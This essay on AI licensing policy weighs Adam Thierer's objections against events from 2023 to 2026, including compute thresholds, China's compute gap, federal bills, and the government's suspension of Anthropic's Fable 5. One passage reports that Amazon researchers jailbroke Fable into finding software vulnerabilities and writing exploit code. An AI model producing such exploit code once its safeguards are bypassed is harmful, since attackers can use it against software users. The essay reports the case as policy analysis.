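This is a good reply to the charge of mass surveillance, but a weaker one to Thierer's broader complaint about state control of computing. Under Plan A, either government could eventually halt the chips in these data centers at any time, and the Xanax comparison includes no similar power. None of the three laws in the table grants that power either, so a government can adopt a compute threshold without adopting Plan A.

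Thierer's objection will become stronger if thresholds stay where they are. Alexander says the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, the $400 million of chips in the example would cost about $67 million after five years and $11 million after ten. A 10^26 threshold would then cover universities and small companies, and enforcing it would mean watching many more people. Regulators could raise the threshold to exempt them, but by then better training methods might have made it possible to build dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. If regulators lowered the threshold to cover those models, as Altman expected they might, they would have to watch even more people.

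### Open-weight models

Thierer told the panel that regulators were considering "sweeping bans" on open-source technologies. None of the three laws bans open-weight models, although developers of open-weight models above the thresholds must meet at least some of the same duties as other developers above them. At Brookings, Lieu did raise the possibility of a ban. He pointed out that OpenAI can repair ChatGPT's safeguards when somebody gets around them, but that users of Meta's open model Llama 2 could remove its safeguards much more easily, and he was undecided about whether the law should allow that.

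Weil and colleagues think existing open models do more good than harm and suggest exempting them. A regulator could narrow the exemption later, but only after showing that open models had materially increased a specific risk and that milder measures would not be enough. Plan A is much stricter and would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander admits this is a "genuine cost to freedom," but doubts that companies would still give away models that cost $10 billion to train.

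Thierer's example was Falcon-180B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates with 180 billion parameters. He asked whether American or European regulators could control it. Its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below both the American and European thresholds, so neither would have applied even if the developers had worked in California or Paris. His question still applies to larger foreign models.

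### China and other rivals

Thierer argues that rival governments would either refuse to limit their computing power or promise to and then cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and immediately began a huge secret weapons program. More than 30 countries, including the United States and China, stayed out of the 1997 treaty against land mines. Researchers could also move to whichever country had the loosest rules.

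Thierer's biological example may be less apt than he thinks. A weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant, but a frontier data center is harder to hide because it needs a lot of land and electricity. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, without help from Beijing.

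Outsiders can detect a large data center more easily than they can learn what happens inside it or measure a country's total computing capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that the United States cannot know how China uses its compute unless sellers identify their customers. So treaty monitors could probably detect a huge new site, but they would need inspections or records to establish what the chips were training.

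To show how strong China already was, Thierer told the panel that the country had 227 of the world's top 500 supercomputers and that the United States had an all-time low of 118. Those numbers were out of date and close to the figures for late 2019. The TOP500 list of June 2023, the latest when he spoke, had 150 American systems and 134 Chinese ones, and the November list had 161 and 104. The newer lists may understate China's strength, because Chinese operators had largely stopped submitting their best machines.

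On the panel, Hendrycks questioned the count itself because he thought it mostly reflected ordinary processors, while American companies dominated the graphics chips that train AI. Many machines on the list do use graphics chips, but he was right that a count of supercomputers is a poor measure of AI capacity. The TOP500 ranks machines on a different kind of calculation from the kind used to train AI, and a small system adds as much to the count as a giant one.

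According to better evidence from 2026, China is far behind in AI compute. Cottier and Bye estimate that the Inner Mongolian site has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, and expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 4 percent as much total compute as Nvidia. Both articles say that American export controls have held Huawei back.

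In 2023 Thierer accepted narrow export controls but predicted that controls on advanced chips could be hard to enforce and that buyers would turn to other sellers. Some buyers have evaded the controls, and Huawei is growing, but the compute gap between the United States and China suggests that a government can restrict compute to some extent. The gap also gives the United States some room to regulate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts a lag in chips and models for about ten years while it tries to catch up in chip production. If that is right, a reporting duty would hardly affect the race.

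Chinese models are much stronger than expected from the chip figures. Thierer's colleague Mark Dalton writes in the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. Zhipu released it in June, and by September Everlyn and colleagues were calling its successor, GLM 5.3, and another Chinese model, Kimi K3, "striking" open-weight releases. Dalton asks whether restricting one company's model controls a dangerous ability or only makes people get it elsewhere.

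Chinese AI development helps Thierer's argument in two ways. An American compute threshold does not bind a developer in Beijing, and anyone in the United States can download the finished model. And if Chinese companies can come close to American models with much less compute, training compute is a poorer guide to what a model can do. These companies may be learning from American models as well as from their own experiments, but either way the threshold would not cover the models they produce.

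Supporters of licensing can reply that a lead of several months is enough time for testing. Alexander estimated in 2026 that open-weight models would take another 6 to 12 months to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, a longer lag than Dalton's figure implies. If Alexander is right, a one-month review of each American model would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of the lead, and a year-long review would use up all of it.

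## Federal bills and de facto licensing in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, senators proposed a compulsory testing program for AI. In June 2026, the federal government delayed new models from Anthropic and OpenAI by two to three weeks each, although Congress had never passed an AI licensing law. A bill much harsher than the senators' proposal followed in September 2026. Each case involves a different kind of government control, only part of which is licensing.

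### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

On September 29, 2025, two years after their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill covers any AI system that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The developer would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and give the energy secretary whatever was needed to run it, which could include the code, training data and trained parameters. Nobody could deploy such a system, even as a free download, without meeting both requirements. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

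Under the bill, the department would test the model and give the developer a report on its risks. The bill is closer to registration than to licensing because it has no approval step, sets no score that the model must reach, and doesn't let the secretary forbid a release because the results were bad. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, instead says developers would have to submit their models for "testing and approval," and quotes Dean Ball's description of the bill as "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI."

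Ball's worry still has some basis. The bill does not define "participate" or give the department a deadline for finishing its tests. A secretary who disliked a model could keep asking for material or insist that its developer had not finished participating. Releasing the model anyway would cost the developer at least $1 million a day. Congress could mostly solve this problem by letting developers release their models after a fixed number of days.

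The duties begin when a company takes steps to start a training run, so the department could examine a model that its developer used only internally. The recalls and consumer laws that Thierer prefers do not allow this.

*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) argues for the bill on the grounds that AI's risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported." The bill presents the program as a way to gather evidence before Congress decides on permanent rules. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to recommend a system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements and perhaps a new agency. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

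Thierer had proposed specialist oversight of frontier models that same month, but at the Commerce Department and without licensing. The bill partly supports his 2023 prediction that rules for models would spread to computing in general, because the secretary's plan would have to outline "automated and continuous monitoring of AI hardware usage" and of cloud computing. But Congress would have to pass another law before any such monitoring began under the plan. The secretary also could not change the 10^26 threshold without a joint resolution, so the department could do little to expand its own authority.

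Under the bill, the department would develop options for Congress, "including potential nationalization." Some critics overstated this power. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* says the department itself could nationalize a technology if it thought a disaster probable enough.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump was due to sign his order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version on June 2.

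Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using classified tests of their cyber capabilities, such as how well they find weaknesses in software. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order sets no standard for release and no penalty for refusing to take part.

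The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." This clause is narrower than the White House later suggested when it cited the clause as proof that companies needed no permission. It stops agencies from using that section to create a license, but it doesn't limit their powers under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves.

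Some supporters of mandatory oversight saw the order as a first step. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) says the order "slams the door" on an FDA for AI while building the "scaffolding" for a mandatory system. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's actions showed that the disclaimer gave developers little protection.

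### What happened to Fable and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable, which has strong safeguards, was for the general public, while Mythos, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

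The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off access to the model for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic cut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

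Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce's legal basis was an "is informed" requirement, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a license for a certain export. This was therefore licensing in the strict sense for foreign users, and Americans lost access as a side effect.

The essay questions whether the department had the authority. The rule it cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. People who use Fable over the internet also receive only its answers, not the model itself, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government might reply that foreign companies can train their own models on those answers. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the order in court on June 23.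 In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

OpenAI had meanwhile been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the model's release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch.

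| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| Legal form | Order under export law | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who kept access | Nobody at first; some American organizations regained Mythos after June 26 | About 20 companies |
| Published standard | None | None |
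| End | Government lifted controls on June 30; Fable returned on July 1 | Public launch on July 9, after a 13-day preview |

Anthropic got Fable back after training a new filter and promising the government earlier access to new models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic says the filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

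GPT-5.6 went through more tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had then given OpenAI a "green light." A White House official rejected the term and said, "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce take a competitor's model off the market. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the preview at the government's request and does not want such a process to become the "long-term default." Calling this de facto licensing assumes that the government would have stopped OpenAI if the company had refused. Nobody tested that assumption, but it was reasonable for a company to make after Fable.

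### Licensing or unchecked discretion

Thierer reacted within days. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), an excerpt from Politico, he said the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic." He did not want "politically unfavored actors" to have to pull models off the global market late on a Friday afternoon to satisfy officials. He also called the government's vetting of models "not voluntary at all."

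There were grounds for suspicion because Anthropic had refused in February to drop its ban on the Pentagon's use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump had responded by barring federal agencies from contracting with the company. But a senior administration official gave a different explanation for the June order, telling Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly to problems with its release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

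OpenAI also had to wait, despite having signed its own Pentagon contract, which politics alone does not explain. The government treated OpenAI more gently, making a request instead of issuing an order, but OpenAI's model was not yet on sale. The government might have been punishing Anthropic or reacting to a jailbreak in a model the public was already using. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot check whether it treated the two companies alike.

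Many critics of the episode still want the government to have power over releases. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, warns that a president could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model and deny it to the Democrats. Yet it says Congress may need to give presidents clear power to restrict models temporarily, and wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override for any restriction. Anthropic likewise says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed," including the administration.

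A well-drafted licensing law would have prevented much of this. It could require officials to publish their standard, give reasons and decide by a deadline, and it could give the company a quick appeal. Anthropic would have had a good argument on appeal because, according to its tests, even its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration of the exploit as Fable.

But the Commerce Department did rely on a statute. It stretched a broad export law, which provides for confidential notices, to cover a service that lawmakers had probably not considered. Congress might well include a similar national-security exception in an AI licensing law, and officials could stretch that too. Courts are also slow by the AI industry's standards. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion Legaltech sued.

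Thierer is therefore right that officials can abuse the power to withhold permission, and that promising to keep a program voluntary does not remove the danger. The episode is weaker evidence against a license with public criteria and a deadline, because neither company had those protections. It also shows that rejecting a licensing law does not guarantee permissionless innovation, since the government may use older powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

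Thierer's prediction that foreign sellers would benefit from American controls also gained some support. Lawfare reports that Sakana, a Japanese AI lab, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." The advertisement is weak evidence that customers switched, but companies abroad had clearly noticed how quickly the US government could cut off their access.

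### The Sanders-Casar bill

On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control," according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. They introduced the bill later that month.

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, regardless of test results. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Only that review process could be licensing, if the regulator had to approve each model.

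Licensing requires officials to distinguish acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. If nobody can control a superintelligent machine, as the sponsors fear, no developer could qualify for a license. The penalties reflect that fear. According to the summary quoted in The Daily Wire, companies would face the "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

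Enforcing the ban would still require somebody to decide which systems are superintelligent. The summary's definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models on sale in 2026 already qualify. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition is stricter, requiring a system to match people in most domains, work autonomously for long stretches and potentially be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. Under Sanders and Casar's definition, either broad human-level ability or the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity is enough. With prison terms this long, such a vague boundary would probably deter a good deal of lawful research.

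In their R Street Institute essay, Thierer and Thielman object to the open-ended pause and to the cabinet-level "Department of Artificial Intelligence" that would monitor and control the technology. They also find an "apparent contradiction" in Sanders's plans. Earlier in the year he had proposed that the government take half of the leading AI companies and share out the gains through a public fund, but a pause would leave less to share. This is a fair objection to a long pause, but it applies less to the ban on superintelligence, since companies could still earn money from weaker systems.

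The bill comes close to the state control of computing that Thierer predicted in 2023. But he had expected licensing to lead to that control, and Congress never created a licensing agency. Sanders and Casar instead proposed a ban directly, partly because of alarming news about AI companies. A supporter of licensing could argue that an earlier, milder law would have reduced the demand for this one.

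### What the companies did

In May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate against requiring government approval before release, the opposite of his position in 2023. The technology leaders who called Trump before the May signing also seem to have wanted less federal review. This is evidence against the idea that the leading companies wanted licensing to protect themselves from competitors, since companies with that motive would be expected to keep asking for it.

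AI industry campaign money went to both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed candidates who favored strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supported candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic's donation could reflect self-interest or sincere concern about safety. Brockman's support for Leading the Future is harder to reconcile with the simple claim that incumbents want licensing.

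OpenAI was still interested in federal rules, and in June 2026 it published its own blueprint for a national framework. A company can oppose prior approval and still want to help write whatever rules Congress adopts. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision.

The voluntary framework that followed Trump's order offers better evidence of capture. The administration showed companies a draft, and they sent back edits, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). At a White House meeting in early August, officials presented the final version but did not let anyone photograph it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies attending, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement, while smaller labs were unhappy with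 the secrecy. The final version had no process for telling the public about incidents involving unreleased models. Because the edits are secret, outsiders cannot know whether the companies removed such a process or the government never proposed one.

Few small developers could match Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power for government testing. A scholar in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* warned of "a bottleneck only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate." But the framework covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), so developers of open-weight models avoid the review. It does not include the "sweeping bans" on open technology that Thierer feared in 2023.

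This looks much like the regulatory capture Thierer predicted, but it happened in a voluntary scheme with no licensing agency. His own alternative relies heavily on soft law, which officials often negotiate with the companies it is supposed to guide. Publishing drafts and giving outsiders a formal chance to comment would help smaller companies more than not requiring a license does.

### The Congress of 2027

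Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will expire and have to be reintroduced. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicts that the new Congress will probably not pass a comprehensive AI law. He expects it to concentrate on investigations and subpoenas while the states pass more laws on chatbots, deepfakes and pricing algorithms.

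In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees more appetite for heavy regulation but notes that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto, which he thinks gives Congress a reason to write a lighter one. The Sanders-Casar bill therefore has almost no chance of becoming law before 2029. A testing program like Hawley and Blumenthal's has a better chance because it already has a Republican sponsor and defers the question of licensing.

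Congress can hold hearings on the Fable order without the president's approval, and those hearings could force the administration to disclose what standard, if any, it applied. A law limiting that kind of discretion will be harder to pass, because Trump would have to agree to restrict his own power over AI releases, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto.
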